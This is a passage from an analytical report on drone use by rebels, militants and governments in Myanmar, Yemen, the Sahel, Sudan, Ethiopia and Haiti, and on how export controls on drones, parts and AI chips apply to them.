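| Falam | None | The military stormed it in spring 2026 |
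| Rakhine State | None | Arakan Army held nearly all of it at the end of 2025 |

The military owed its biggest gains in the north-east wholly or partly to Chinese mediation, though accounts differ on some towns. Stratsea attributes the return of Nawnghkio, Kyaukme and Hsipaw to the October talks, but ACLED reports that the TNLA left Nawnghkio in July, and the BBC's *Myanmar's army is taking back territory with relentless air strikes* gives more weight to the bombing. Mediation and bombing probably both contributed, since a group under heavy bombardment has more reason to accept a mediator's terms. The military also won in Falam without a ceasefire. In Rakhine, its air power and drones were not enough, though the army had put more of its effort into other fronts.

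### What China's export limits did

In September 2024 Myanmar's rulers asked China to stop drones and other dual-use goods from reaching the resistance, and China tightened its controls from November. An expert told ACLED that the price of a farm drone had risen from the equivalent of $3,000 in 2023 to about $6,250. China's closure of some border crossings and Myanmar's high inflation and falling currency also contributed to the increase.

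The resistance's strikes had been falling sharply since early 2024, well before China acted, so the limits can't have started its decline. Part of that early fall may reflect the end of Operation 1027's first phase. But the limits made each drone lost to a jammer much harder to replace. Suppose a $3,000 farm drone survives 20 flights, at a cost of $150 a flight. Slightly more than doubling its price raises this to about $310. Better jammers that cut its life to five flights, at the old price, raise it to $600. Together they raise it to $1,250, more than eight times as much. The numbers of flights are illustrative, but the two effects multiply whatever the true figures are, so a modest export control can badly hurt a force that is already losing drones quickly.

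Small groups suffered most. Su Mon Thant said that while resistance groups were trying to get two drones in three months, the military could order a thousand from China at once. The Kachin Independence Army (KIA), a large ethnic army in the north, has the resources to keep flying drones. Zachary Abuza, who studies the region's insurgencies at the US National War College, thinks China slowed the resistance's buying but "certainly didn't stop it". The FPV attacks of 2026 support his view.

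China also restricted drone sales only to the enemies of Myanmar's military. It sold drones to the military and helped its factories make munitions for them, so the gap between the two sides narrowed as the military gained drones and they became harder for its enemies to get. An export control that slowed both sides equally might have left the balance roughly where it was.

### Fibre-optic drones, an airport and the war in late 2026

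Sources disagree about whether the resistance has adopted fibre-optic drones to counter jamming. Narang (2025), a retired Indian brigadier, writes that it has, while Arnold says it did not, even during 2025. Perhaps only a few groups tried them, which would fit both accounts. The military may have used them first. A local source in Burma News International's *Junta launches suicide drone attacks on villages in Mawkmai* says that troops and an allied militia in southern Shan were flying cable-guided FPVs. This is a single claim from one side, and the military would seem to have little need for cable against opponents with few jammers, unless terrain or accuracy was the reason.

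In February 2026 drones twice reached the airport at Myitkyina, the capital of Kachin State. The military said its air defences shot down several FPV drones on the 12th before they hit anything, though flights were cancelled. On the 20th a drone damaged the nose, fuselage and tail of a passenger plane that was about to leave for Mandalay. Nobody claimed the attack, but the government blamed the KIA and the People's Defence Forces. Stratsea mentions another theory, that the drone was heading for the army's Northern Command, which shares a fence with the airport, and hit the plane after guards shot it down. The military retaliated with drones around the KIA's headquarters and air strikes on five townships. If one of the autonomous militias was responsible, neither the KIA nor the shadow government could have ordered it to stop.

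Evidence of interceptor drones in Myanmar is limited. *The Growing Drone Wars In Myanmar* (Kannan, 2026) describes resistance groups starting to use FPVs against aircraft but calls much of the evidence fragmentary and hard to verify. In the best-known case, in May 2025, the KIA said it had shot down a military helicopter with an FPV. The military blamed a mechanical fault, but analysts who studied the video thought a drone appeared to approach just before an explosion near the rotor. *Myanmar’s resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone* (Midgard OSINT Review, 2026) finds repeated attacks on helicopters as they unload, but has low confidence in each claim of damage. The tactic makes sense because the army has lost control of many roads and supplies isolated garrisons by air.

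The Arakan Army has meanwhile learned to jam drones. In September 2026 local military sources said the group was bringing down the large drones that carried food and ammunition to a besieged air defence base in the Magway region, according to Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*. Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026), citing resistance officials, reports that Myanmar's military turned to FPV drones near the Thai border in November, after heavy infantry losses and after its stray shells had landed in Thailand.

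The front is still shifting. The KIA took an outpost in northern Shan that month and cut a military supply route from Mandalay, according to DVB's *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State* (2026). A few days later, Militarnyi's *Myanmar Military Strikes Rebel-Held Areas, Killing 49 and Injuring More Than 90* (2026) reported bombardments in the west and east of the country.

### How much drones explain

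Drones probably explain much of the resistance's success in 2023 and 2024. The ethnic armies had fought for decades but could not take heavily fortified towns, and farm drones gave them something close to artillery. Arnold thinks the war might not have reached its present scale without drones. But Myanmar's army was also exhausted, and China was tolerating the attack.

Drones explain less of the military's recovery. It began to overtake the resistance in recorded drone strikes about sixteen months after Operation 1027, which is quick for an army with a reputation for rigid doctrine. That alone would most likely have produced a stalemate, with the military's garrisons safer behind jammers and the resistance still holding the towns it had won. To retake towns, the military also needed infantry, which it got through conscription, air strikes from its large air force, and fewer enemies, which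 Chinese intervention brought about. Myers likewise attributes the resistance's setbacks to its divisions, its shortage of arms and Chinese intervention, with the military's better drones as one factor among several.

Observers have predicted this war poorly. Many expected the junta to collapse between 2023 and 2025. In March 2025, Abuza and Nyein Nyein Thant Aung warned in *Too Little, Too Late* that Chinese aid might not turn the tide, but it did, at least in part. In April 2026, Morgan Michaels of IISS expected the broader resistance movement to fade away, while Myers argued in June that a junta victory was not inevitable. So far, the autumn's fighting fits Myers's view better. ACLED judged at the end of 2025 that the military could not effectively control the areas it had just retaken.

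### What other governments could copy

Ukraine's method depends on irregulars who want to serve the state. Ukrainian irregulars did because a foreign army had invaded, and the state could afford to equip them. Its 2025 budget for domestic drones was about eighteen times Mali's annual military spending. Cartels have no loyalty to the state, and JNIM wants to replace Mali's government. The method might work with local defence militias, but Mexico tried enrolling Michoacán's militias in a rural police force in 2014 and dissolved the force two years later.

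Nearly any government could copy some of what Myanmar's rulers did. Farm drones and jammers are for sale, and letting captains call in air strikes costs nothing. Conscription is harder, since a government that can't police its provinces will struggle to draft young men there.

China's role in Myanmar is the hardest part for other governments to reproduce. China made most of the drones on both sides, shared a border with the ethnic armies and could reduce their ammunition at will, so it could arm one side, cut supplies to the other and then offer to mediate. Mali's government has Russian fighters, but Russia doesn't control what the Tuareg rebels or JNIM buy. Yemen's recognised government had Saudi jets for years, but the Houthis kept receiving weapons from Iran. The United States has great influence over Mexico, but the cartels can buy drones from ordinary shops. All these governments might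 match their opponents' drones in a year or two, as Myanmar's did, and still face opponents whose supplies nobody could cut off.

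## Whether drones give armed groups territory and rule

Drones helped Myanmar's resistance take towns that it later lost, so hitting a garrison is evidently different from holding the town it defends. An armed group can hope to gain tactical hits, bargaining power, territory and rule from its drones. A tactical hit destroys a vehicle or kills soldiers. Bargaining power makes others change their behaviour for fear of the next hit, as shipping companies did when they sent their fleets around Africa. Territory is a place where the group can move openly and government forces can't. Rule means that residents pay the group's taxes, take their disputes to its courts and expect it to keep order.

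Scholars who disagree about drones and power are often talking about different items on this list.

### The argument from open technology

In *Power to the People* (2019), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin divides technologies into closed and open. Governments develop closed ones, such as nuclear weapons, and restrict who gets them. Anyone can buy open ones, alter them and show others how. She argues that armed groups rarely pick the most advanced weapon available and instead want something cheap, simple, easy to carry and useful for several purposes. Small drones fit that description well.

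Her main precedents are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for blasting rock, and within two decades revolutionaries were using it against governments. The Kalashnikov gave guerrillas with very little training an automatic weapon. These precedents are better evidence that such weapons help armed groups carry out attacks than that they help them rule. The anarchist bombers of the late nineteenth century frightened whole cities without bringing down a government. Many guerrillas with Kalashnikovs did win their wars, but usually with a disciplined organisation or a foreign state behind them.

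In her brief for the Egmont Institute, Delina Goxho writes that drone warfare is now open to "any militia, any rebel movement willing to find a supplier". She thinks it is mainly the idea that spreads, namely that a cheap drone with a camera can cancel a better-equipped army's advantage. When JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, bombed army positions in Burkina Faso from FPV drones in February 2025, it was copying both the armies it fights and the use of drones in Ukraine.

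A lot depends on the supplier, though. A group that buys quadcopters from a shop is using an open technology in Cronin's sense. Long-range drones from a friendly government are closer to a closed technology, because the government can stop sending them. Several of Goxho's own examples involve drones supplied by governments.

### Why sceptics expect less

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, treat air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding. An attacking aircraft has to find its target before the defender finds it, while the defender has to spot the aircraft and conceal its own troops and radars. Both sides need sensors, jammers, decoys and a great deal of practice. Drones face the same contest as other aircraft, and are often slow and vulnerable. The researchers tested this on the fighting in western Libya in 2019 and 2020, the Syrian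 civil war and the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. They found that drones needed support from other forces to be effective, and that the side that had not mastered hiding and finding suffered heavy losses. That favours well-organised forces, which are more often armies than rebels.

However, the wars they studied came before the mass use of FPVs, and the drones that drew most attention in them were large aircraft costing millions. An FPV pilot can sit in a cellar, the drone flies for a few minutes, and losing fifty of them is tolerable. These differences are a serious objection to applying their result to cheap drones. Their best reply is that the targets have changed. Defenders now look for pilots, workshops and radio links, and Myanmar's junta did recover once it learned to jam its opponents and hide from them.

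In *Nonstate Warfare* (2021), the American political scientist Stephen Biddle places armed groups on a scale from guerrillas who withdraw whenever a stronger force arrives to forces that defend ground as a regular army would. A group's place on the scale depends partly on its weapons, but also on how mature its institutions are and how much its leaders stand to lose. Defending ground under modern fire takes small units that spread out, use cover and help each other when no commander is watching. A warlord who fears his own lieutenants won't train them to act independently. On this view, two groups with identical drones should end up with very different amounts of territory if their institutions or their leaders' stakes differ enough.

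Zachary Abuza argues that holding ground needs troops. A drone can't search a house or guard a bridge all night. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual suggested about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 residents. By that rule JNIM, which most estimates put at around 6,000 fighters, could hold places with about 300,000 people in total, under 1% of the combined population of Mali and Burkina Faso.

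JNIM's influence reaches much further than that, which is the best answer to Abuza. A government has to protect everyone every night, while an insurgent group only has to persuade villagers that it will come back and punish whoever helped the army. A drone overhead makes that threat more believable, so each fighter can intimidate more people.

The war in Ukraine suggests that drones are better at denying ground than at taking it. According to the Egmont Institute, drones inflict around three-quarters of Russian battlefield casualties, and Russian soldiers now advance in twos and threes to avoid being seen. Russia and Ukraine have more drones than any other armies, and these have mostly made it harder for both sides to move. If the same is true for weaker forces, drones could weaken the state's monopoly on force without giving anyone else control, which sceptics may also miss if they look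 only for territorial gains.

Roadside bombs can also stop patrols, and insurgents had millions of them before they had drones. The difference is probably reach, since a drone pilot can choose a target several kilometres from any road.

### How the Saudi-Houthi war resumed

The Houthis are the hardest case for the sceptics, because they have hit targets, they have bargaining power, and they hold and govern territory. They are also at war again. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) traces the collapse of their four-year truce with Saudi Arabia to a dispute over passenger flights. On 3 July an Iranian airliner landed in Sana'a, after more than a decade of restrictions on flights there. Yemen's government called this a breach of its sovereignty. On 13 July air strikes made the runway unusable just before another Iranian flight was due. The government said it had ordered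 the strikes, but the Houthis blamed Saudi Arabia and fired ballistic missiles at the Saudi airport at Abha.

Later that month the Houthis said they had attacked two Saudi oil tankers with drones and ballistic missiles, for breaking a blockade they had declared. They then attacked refineries at Jizan and Yanbu on the Saudi Red Sea coast.

In August three Houthi military sources told AFP that the group also planned a ground advance south along the coast, according to Arab News' *Yemen govt warns Houthis plan to turn Bab Al-Mandab into ‘Red Sea’s* (2026). The goal was the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern entrance to the Red Sea.

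### The fight for the coast

The port of Mocha is about 75 km from the strait, according to *Briefing by the UN Special Envoy for Yemen, Hans Grundberg*, delivered to the Security Council during the offensive. The Houthis captured Mocha on 10 September and took Mayyun Island, in the strait, a day later.

In early October, Yemen's government responded with an offensive that it said involved 100,000 troops (Ben Ari, *Yemen government launches major ground offensive as Houthis advance on Taiz*, 2026). On 5 October, the Saudi-led coalition announced that it had recaptured key areas around the strait (PBS News, *Saudi-backed coalition forces Houthis from several areas around key strait*, 2026). Altman also saw Houthi gains eroding but wasn't sure the offensive could last (*Houthis Lose Ground Along Strategic Bab Al Mandeb Strait In Saudi-Backed Counteroffensive*, 2026).

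The Yemeni government's offensive slowed quickly. Xinhua's *Yemen gov't offensive makes little headway amid continued fighting* (2026), published on 20 October, reports that the Houthis still held both Mocha and Mayyun. A source in the Giants Brigades, one of the government's stronger forces, told the agency that progress was slow because the Houthis were entrenched and used missiles and drones heavily, and because the government's allies coordinated poorly. The source also blamed the absence of the UAE, which had pulled its forces out of Yemen earlier in the year.

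The Emirati withdrawal seems to deserve more attention than the drones. Emirati-backed troops had retaken the strait in 2015 and Mocha in 2017, and the Houthis had armed drones for years afterwards without getting either place back. They gained ground elsewhere in 2020 and 2021, mostly in al-Jawf and Marib provinces, but never took the city of Marib. In January 2022 the Giants Brigades, with Emirati support, drove them out of several districts in Shabwa. So a large drone arsenal did not keep the Houthis from losing ground to capable infantry, and the coast fell only after the Emiratis had left. Drones and missiles probably helped the Houthis more in October, when they were defending what they had taken, as the idea of denial would predict.

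By mid-November the government was explaining a pullback near the strait. Arab News' *Yemeni presidency* (2026) quotes it calling the redeployment a "calculated military move".

### What hit Saudi Arabia

On 13 October the coalition announced that it had "neutralized" the capabilities that the Houthis used to threaten Saudi Arabia and the southern Red Sea (Arab News, *Coalition says it ‘neutralized’ Houthi capabilities used to threaten Saudi Arabia*, 2026). Six weeks later the Houthis claimed attacks on Riyadh that struck the tallest tower in its financial district. *Saudis down missiles targeting capital after Yemen port strikes* (2026), an AFP report published by Al-Monitor, says that Saudi Arabia has struggled to protect even its most sensitive sites.

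Many accounts run drones and missiles together. The table lists the attacks for which the accounts give some idea of the weapons.

| 2026 | Target | Weapons | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Abha airport | Ballistic missiles | Coalition intercepted them |
| 22 July | Two Saudi tankers | Drones and ballistic missiles | Houthis claimed the attack |
| Early October | Saudi oil facilities | Missiles and drones | Houthis claimed the attacks |
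| Late November | Riyadh | Two ballistic missiles | Saudi forces intercepted them |
| Late November | Western Saudi Arabia | Cruise missile | Saudi forces intercepted it |
| Late November | Near Jeddah's port | Drone | Saudi forces intercepted it |

The last three rows come from a single Saudi statement. It covers only what the defences brought down, so it doesn't show what hit the tower. Still, the weapons the Saudis reported stopping on their way to the capital were ballistic missiles, while the drone they reported was near a coastal port.

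Saudi leaders may fear Houthi missiles more than drones because missiles leave much less time for interception. Riyadh is roughly 1,000 km from Houthi territory. A drone flying at 190 km/h needs more than five hours to get there, while a ballistic missile takes about ten minutes. Drones can distract and exhaust the defences or hit a poorly guarded oil plant, but a heavily defended capital has several chances to shoot one down. If Saudi leaders do fear missiles more, the Houthis owe much of their bargaining power to the part of their arsenal that depends most on Iran, which weakens the case that cheap, open technology gave them that power.

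Merchant ships such as tankers, by contrast, are slow and have no air defences, so a drone that would never get through to Riyadh can still threaten them.

### What the Houthis want for it

In October Rayed Krimly, a Saudi deputy foreign minister, said the Houthis had refused an invitation to meet in Oman some weeks earlier, according to Naharnet's *Saudi Arabia says Houthis declined to meet in Oman in recent weeks* (2026). On 30 November the Houthis proposed a ceasefire, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Houthis offer ceasefire proposal to Saudi Arabia*. Its seven points include reopening airports and seaports in both countries, ending blockades and attacks on civilian infrastructure, releasing all detainees and allowing unrestricted oil exports. The oil revenue would pay public-sector salaries throughout Yemen. Riyadh had not replied by then.

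It is hard to tell whether the Houthis made the offer from strength, having just hit Riyadh, or because Saudi strikes on their ports were hurting them. Either way, their terms show what they think their weapons can win them. They want ports, flights and wages for teachers and clerks, without which it is hard to govern. Drones and missiles can at most force someone else to provide these. The proposal also refers to a ceasefire "between Yemen and Saudi Arabia", with the Houthis speaking for Yemen. A Saudi signature would bring them closer to the recognition that Yemen's official government still has.

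The Houthis control the people in their territory through police, prisons and tax offices, and could do so without drones. Security Council Report cites UN findings of widespread sexual violence in Houthi-controlled areas, including in detention and to suppress dissent, and the group has also arbitrarily detained aid workers and diplomats.

The ground war remained undecided in early December. On 24 November the government's army promised that Aden, its main southern city, "will hold" (Kossaify, 2026). Two days later it reported clashes 80 km from Sana'a. Casualties since August had passed 13,000, or more than a hundred a day (Middle East Monitor, 2026). On 4 December government forces said they had repelled a Houthi attack south of Taiz (Euronews Arabic, 2026), and coalition aircraft bombed Houthi positions around the city the same day (Khabar News Agency, 2026). Most of these reports come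 from the government's side, but they agree that each army was still losing infantry over ground that neither could secure with aircraft, missiles or drones.

### Jihadist groups in the Sahel

JNIM had much of its influence before it had armed drones. In June 2022, before the first known JNIM drone bombings in 2023, a mediator for the West African bloc ECOWAS said that Burkina Faso's government controlled only about 60% of the country. Only a handful of ISWAP's attacks around Lake Chad in 2025 involved drones, so drones can't account for much of that group's strength either.

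Drones seem to have made JNIM's attacks more effective. Sahelian armies used to have an overwhelming advantage in aerial surveillance, but the Egmont Institute describes jihadists now using commercial drones for live reconnaissance. Locating machine guns before an assault may help JNIM more than any munitions the drones drop. In May 2025 JNIM overran the army base in Djibo, a besieged town in northern Burkina Faso, and left after some hours. Biddle would expect this of a loose coalition of local commanders, which can win a battle but would be bombed if it tried to defend the town as an army would.

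JNIM gained its greatest bargaining power with hardly any drones. From September 2025 its fighters, relying almost entirely on rifles and motorbikes, attacked fuel convoys on the roads to Mali's capital, Bamako. By late October the government had closed schools nationwide for lack of fuel.

JNIM rules by collecting religious taxes, running courts and making deals with villages that agree to stop helping the army. All this depends on people who know the village. Islamist judges settled land disputes in the Sahel long before quadcopters arrived there, though a drone may help to enforce a deal by warning the village that someone is watching.

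### Sudan's Rapid Support Forces

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that has fought Sudan's army since April 2023, come closer to being a rebel force with its own air power, though they have no air force. According to the Egmont Institute, the RSF received Chinese-made one-way attack drones and Serbian-made bomb-dropping quadcopters, allegedly through Chad and Libya, with the UAE as the principal backer. The UAE denies arming them. Sudan's army has Iranian and Turkish drones.

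Both sides got their most capable drones from governments competing for influence, and either could lose access to them if its patron withdrew its support. These drones are therefore hardly open technology in Cronin's sense.

Drone strikes in Sudan's war have killed at least 2,200 people, 80% of them in 2025, according to ACLED figures that Goxho cites. That is about 150 deaths a month in 2025, roughly seven times the earlier rate. The two sides still traded ground that year, which suggests that drones do not deliver territory. The army recaptured Khartoum in March, and in October the RSF took El Fasher, the last big city in Darfur outside its control, after a siege of about eighteen months. The RSF had overrun the other Darfur state capitals in 2023, when drone deaths were much rarer.

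Drones contributed to the siege of El Fasher, mostly by terrorising people who couldn't leave. One RSF strike on a shelter for displaced people killed at least 57. But the RSF also surrounded the city with troops and an earth wall, and starved its residents.

The RSF struck a kindergarten and a hospital in Kalogi, South Kordofan, on 4 December 2025, not in December 2024 as Goxho writes. Within days, the World Health Organization reported 114 dead, 63 of them children. The attack came some weeks after El Fasher fell, when the RSF were pushing into Kordofan. The earlier date would make it look like part of the fighting before the army retook Khartoum.

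In 2025 the RSF also announced its own government, based in the Darfur city of Nyala, but no foreign state recognised it at the time. RSF troops looted many of the places they captured and carried out mass killings in El Fasher. This fits Biddle's emphasis on institutions, since drones let the RSF strike towns hundreds of kilometres away but did not make its soldiers able to govern them.

### When governments fly the drones

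Most of the armed drones that kill people in fragile states probably belong to governments or come from them. Many are much larger than an FPV and carry guided bombs. A Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger fly, costs millions of dollars. Strikes in Ethiopia's Amhara region have killed an average of about nine people each, while armed groups' attacks in Haugstvedt's worldwide count killed fewer than one. The records differ in how they select attacks, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

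Ethiopia also provides the strongest evidence that drones can rescue a government. In late 2021, rebels from the Tigray region were advancing towards the capital. Goxho cites 51 suspicious cargo flights in September and October, 45 from the UAE and six from Iran, as the government rushed to arm itself. By the end of December, the rebels had retreated to Tigray. Long supply lines and the government's mass recruitment also worked against them, but many observers give the drones a large share of the credit for the retreat.

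The same drones then became a routine way of fighting in places the government couldn't police. On 7 January 2022 a strike on a school compound in Dedebit, where displaced families were sleeping in tents, killed at least 57 civilians. An insurgency that began in Amhara in 2023 has lasted through years of strikes. By late 2024 drone strikes had contributed to the closure of 4,000 schools there. A state that can bomb a district but can't keep its schools open still has the use of force there, but it isn't providing the services that make people want a state.

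The pattern is similar in the Sahel. Human Rights Watch found that three drone strikes by Burkina Faso's army in 2023, two on markets and one on a funeral, killed at least 60 civilians. Drone Wars UK, a British campaign group, verified at least 943 civilian deaths in more than 50 incidents across six African countries between late 2021 and late 2024, and the true number is almost certainly higher. Goxho argues that drones lower the threshold for using force because they put no pilot at risk. That seems right, but a government without drones might have sent more soldiers and militias, who have also massacred villagers in the Sahel.

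Bombing has had different effects on insurgents in different wars. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) compared who controlled South Vietnamese hamlets before and after American bombing, and found that the bombing shifted control towards the insurgents. *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Johnston and Sarbahi, 2016) found that militant attacks fell in areas the drones had struck. Precision and intelligence may explain the difference, since American operators in Pakistan could watch a house for days before striking. A Sahelian air force that bombs a market because some motorbikes are parked there is acting more like the Americans in Vietnam, so its strikes are more likely to push people towards the insurgents. Nobody has yet done an equally careful study of African drone strikes.

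Haiti's government went further and brought in a private company, Vectus Global, owned by the American security contractor Erik Prince. From March 2025 a task force under the prime minister, with the company's help, used small explosive drones against the gangs that held most of Port-au-Prince. Prince told Reuters that August that he had a ten-year agreement to fight the gangs and, later, to help collect taxes at the border. Human Rights Watch counted more than 1,200 people killed in the strikes by January 2026, at least 17 of them children. A September 2025 strike aimed at a gang leader's birthday gathering killed eight children, according to a Haitian rights group. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said most of the strikes were likely unlawful.

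The contractors had the government's permission, so hiring them did not in itself breach the state's monopoly on force. But no elected officials were in office to give that permission, and the police often couldn't enter the neighbourhoods that the drones hit. The drones made it dangerous for gang leaders to appear in the street, which the police had not managed in years, but the strikes did not bring police or courts into those neighbourhoods afterwards. The arrangement would also last only as long as the company stayed, and Yemen's government lost a lot of territory in 2026 when a foreign partner left.

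## Export controls on drones, parts and AI

Turkey could have blocked the sale of armed Bayraktar drones to Mali and Burkina Faso, because exporting them requires its government's approval, but the quadcopters that JNIM flies against the two countries' armies probably needed no approval. Governments designed the main rules on trade in drones, parts and AI when dangerous unmanned aircraft were large, expensive and hard to build.

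### Finished drones

The oldest of these rules is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the United States and six other countries set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It now has 35 members. They apply it through their own laws and tell each other which exports they have refused, but the arrangement is informal and voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. It has no inspectors, and a member that ignores it faces little more than complaints.

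The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) sorts unmanned aircraft by range and payload. Category I covers those that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and members are supposed to refuse nearly all such exports. Category II covers other drones with a range of 300 km or more, and members judge those exports case by case.

| Aircraft | Flies 300 km | Carries 500 kg | Under the MTCR |
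|---|---|---|---|
| Camera quadcopter | No | No | Not covered |
| FPV drone | No | No | Not covered |
| Shahed-136 | Yes | No | Category II |
| MQ-9 Reaper | Yes | Yes | Category I |

The best consumer quadcopters would need about ten times their present range to reach even Category II. The Shahed's place in the table makes little practical difference because Iran isn't a member. DroneXL (2026) argues that cheap drones are dangerous because of how many a factory can make and how fast it can adapt them, which a limit on range and load doesn't address.

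The United States has loosened its reading of Category I twice. In 2020 it decided to treat some Category I drones that fly slower than 800 km/h as Category II, according to the defence publisher Janes. In September 2025 it began to review exports of large drones as if they were manned fighter jets. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* says the change made it possible to sell more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia and opened the way for sales to the UAE. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, an American official said the aim was to stop "ceding that space to Turkey and China".

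Several Arab governments bought Chinese armed drones while Washington was refusing to sell them American ones. The US refusals probably delayed some purchases, but they did not keep armed drones out of the region.

These changes would affect armed groups through the governments that arm them, and no cartel will get a Reaper as a result. The UAE, for instance, allegedly arms Sudan's RSF, and a government that can buy more weapons has more to pass on.

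The second arrangement, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its list covers less capable drones than the MTCR's, including those that can fly out of the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for at least half an hour if they also fly stably in gusts of 46 km/h. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, gives its Mavic 3 a flight time of 46 minutes and a wind limit of about 43 km/h, so one of the best-known drones of the war in Ukraine falls just short of the threshold. All members have to agree on every change to the list, so Russia, which is a member, can block changes.

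American rules for civil drones use similar limits, and the Commerce Department relaxed them this year. An interim rule in January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), eased controls on drones that had needed a licence for most countries. For exports to allies and partners, these included some drones that fly for 30 to 60 minutes and some that reach 300 km with lighter loads (Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements for Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026)). The department issued a final rule on 13 August, the same day the White House put tariffs of up to 100% on imported drones (DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026)). Both steps were mainly meant to help American manufacturers.

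### China's rules

China makes most of the world's small drones and belongs to neither arrangement, so its own rules matter more than either. In September 2023 it began to require licences for certain drone engines, sensors and radio equipment, and put temporary controls on some consumer drones. A year later it dropped the temporary controls (The News International, *China to adjust drone export controls*) and adjusted the standards for components such as infrared cameras and target-marking lasers.

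It replaced them with a ban on exporting any unlisted civilian drone for military or terrorist use. Fortune (2024) describes this as a ban on all unregulated drones that "can be used" for such purposes, which would cover nearly every quadcopter on sale. In practice, the ban depends on what the exporter knows, or ought to know, about the buyer. This is a sensible rule for a product that both farmers and militias want, but a shop that sells to a trader in Dubai can truthfully say it didn't know the drone would end up in Mali.

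China can enforce its rules when it wants to. Its limits on sales to Myanmar's resistance helped to double the price of a farm drone in the country. But China was acting on behalf of a neighbouring government, had its own pipelines at risk, and could close border crossings. It has much less reason to investigate a few dozen quadcopters bound for the Sahel, and even large orders can get through, as the hundreds of commercial drones in the Houthi cargo of 2024 did.

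The most relevant new measure is a change to China's export declarations. Since 30 June 2026, Chinese exporters have had to declare whether a drone is subject to export control and cite its control code. Online sellers, who could previously file parcels under a four-digit product code, must now give all ten digits (Jp¥online's *China Tightens Export Declarations on Machine Tools and Drones From June 30* (2026)). This should let customs officers search for odd patterns, such as hundreds of small parcels of drone parts going to one address in a port city. But sellers can still lie on the form, and there is no public evidence yet that anyone is running such searches.

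China's other measures in 2026 targeted the United States. In June it barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American organisations, including drone makers, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026) reports that on 5 August China ordered a strict case-by-case review of exports of controlled drones and key components to the United States. In *China Tightens Drone Export Controls, Adding New Pressure to U.S. Supply Chains*, McNabb (2026) expects this to make things harder for American manufacturers. China and the United States could do more than anyone else to keep drones from armed groups, but for much of the year both used drone rules against each other.

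### Parts, procurement networks and the UN

Parts are harder to control than finished drones because most of them aren't specific to weapons. China's export control list focuses on better components, such as high-precision motion sensors, while a $500 FPV drone is made mostly of parts a hobbyist would buy. Long-range drones need some larger and less common parts, such as engines, which is one reason investigators learned so much about the Houthis' supply line from seizures.

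The United States tries to fill the gap by restricting exports according to their destination. Since February 2023 it has required a licence to send a list of ordinary electronics to Iran, including many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. It wrote the list after investigators found such parts in Iranian drones. Conflict Armament Research nonetheless found American and other Western components in Iranian weapons that authorities seized in 2024 and 2025. Some of those parts may have left the factory before the rule took effect, but the trade clearly continued.

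Sanctions target the buyers. The US Treasury freezes the American assets of companies and people who supply the Houthis, and it can punish foreign banks that do business with them. Its largest action against the group, in September 2025, listed 32 people and companies and four ships, including suppliers in China. A listed network loses its bank accounts and its more cautious suppliers, then registers another company, which may take a week. Ten months after the Treasury's action, Yemen's government disclosed the two shipments of Chinese missile parts bound for Hodeidah. The shipments don't prove that sanctions failed, because nobody knows how many more there would have been without sanctions, but they suggest that the delay is short for a buyer with money.

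The United Nations has the broadest prohibitions. Security Council Resolution 1373, from 2001, requires every state to cut off the supply of weapons to terrorists. Resolution 2370, from 2017, focuses on weapons and mentions unmanned aircraft and their components. The Council has also embargoed arms to the Houthis since 2015 and to armed groups in Darfur since 2004.

The UN Security Council leaves enforcement of its resolutions to member states, and weapons still reach the Houthis and, allegedly, the RSF. The resolutions also apply unevenly. The Council's sanctions list includes JNIM and ISWAP but not Mexico's cartels, and Myanmar's military, which has bombed schools and villages, isn't under a UN arms embargo.

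### Small computers and data-centre chips

American limits on AI chips get far more attention than any of these rules, and they have almost no effect on drones. The Commerce Department gives each chip a score:

score = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

The October 2023 rule requires a licence to export chips that score 4,800 or more to certain countries. A small computer that does 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 800, a sixth of that threshold. A lower tier begins at 1,600, but it covers only chips meant for data centres.

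| Chip or limit | Score |
|---|---|
| Small module, 100 trillion 8-bit operations | 800 |
| Lower tier, data-centre chips only | from 1,600 |
| Main threshold since 2023 | 4,800 |
| Strongest modules for robots, 2025 | over 8,000 |
| Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip | about 15,800 |
| Case-by-case review for China, January 2026 | under 21,000 |

The most capable computers made for robots exceed the export-control threshold. But they cost thousands of dollars and use far more power than a small quadcopter can spare, and a drone doesn't need one to stay locked on a target.

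Changes since 2023 have mostly concerned the most powerful chips. In May 2025 the department abandoned a plan to limit exports of advanced chips to most of the world. In January 2026 it began considering applications to export chips like the H200 to China, which it had previously refused almost automatically. To cover the small module, the department would have to cut the main threshold by five sixths, and the rule would then also cover ordinary gaming graphics cards and the computers in many new cars. Mexico isn't among the restricted destinations anyway.

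The department wrote the rule to slow the training of very large AI models, which takes thousands of the best chips running for weeks. Although those chips are expensive and few companies make them, people still smuggle them. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had shipped or tried to ship at least $160 million worth to China.

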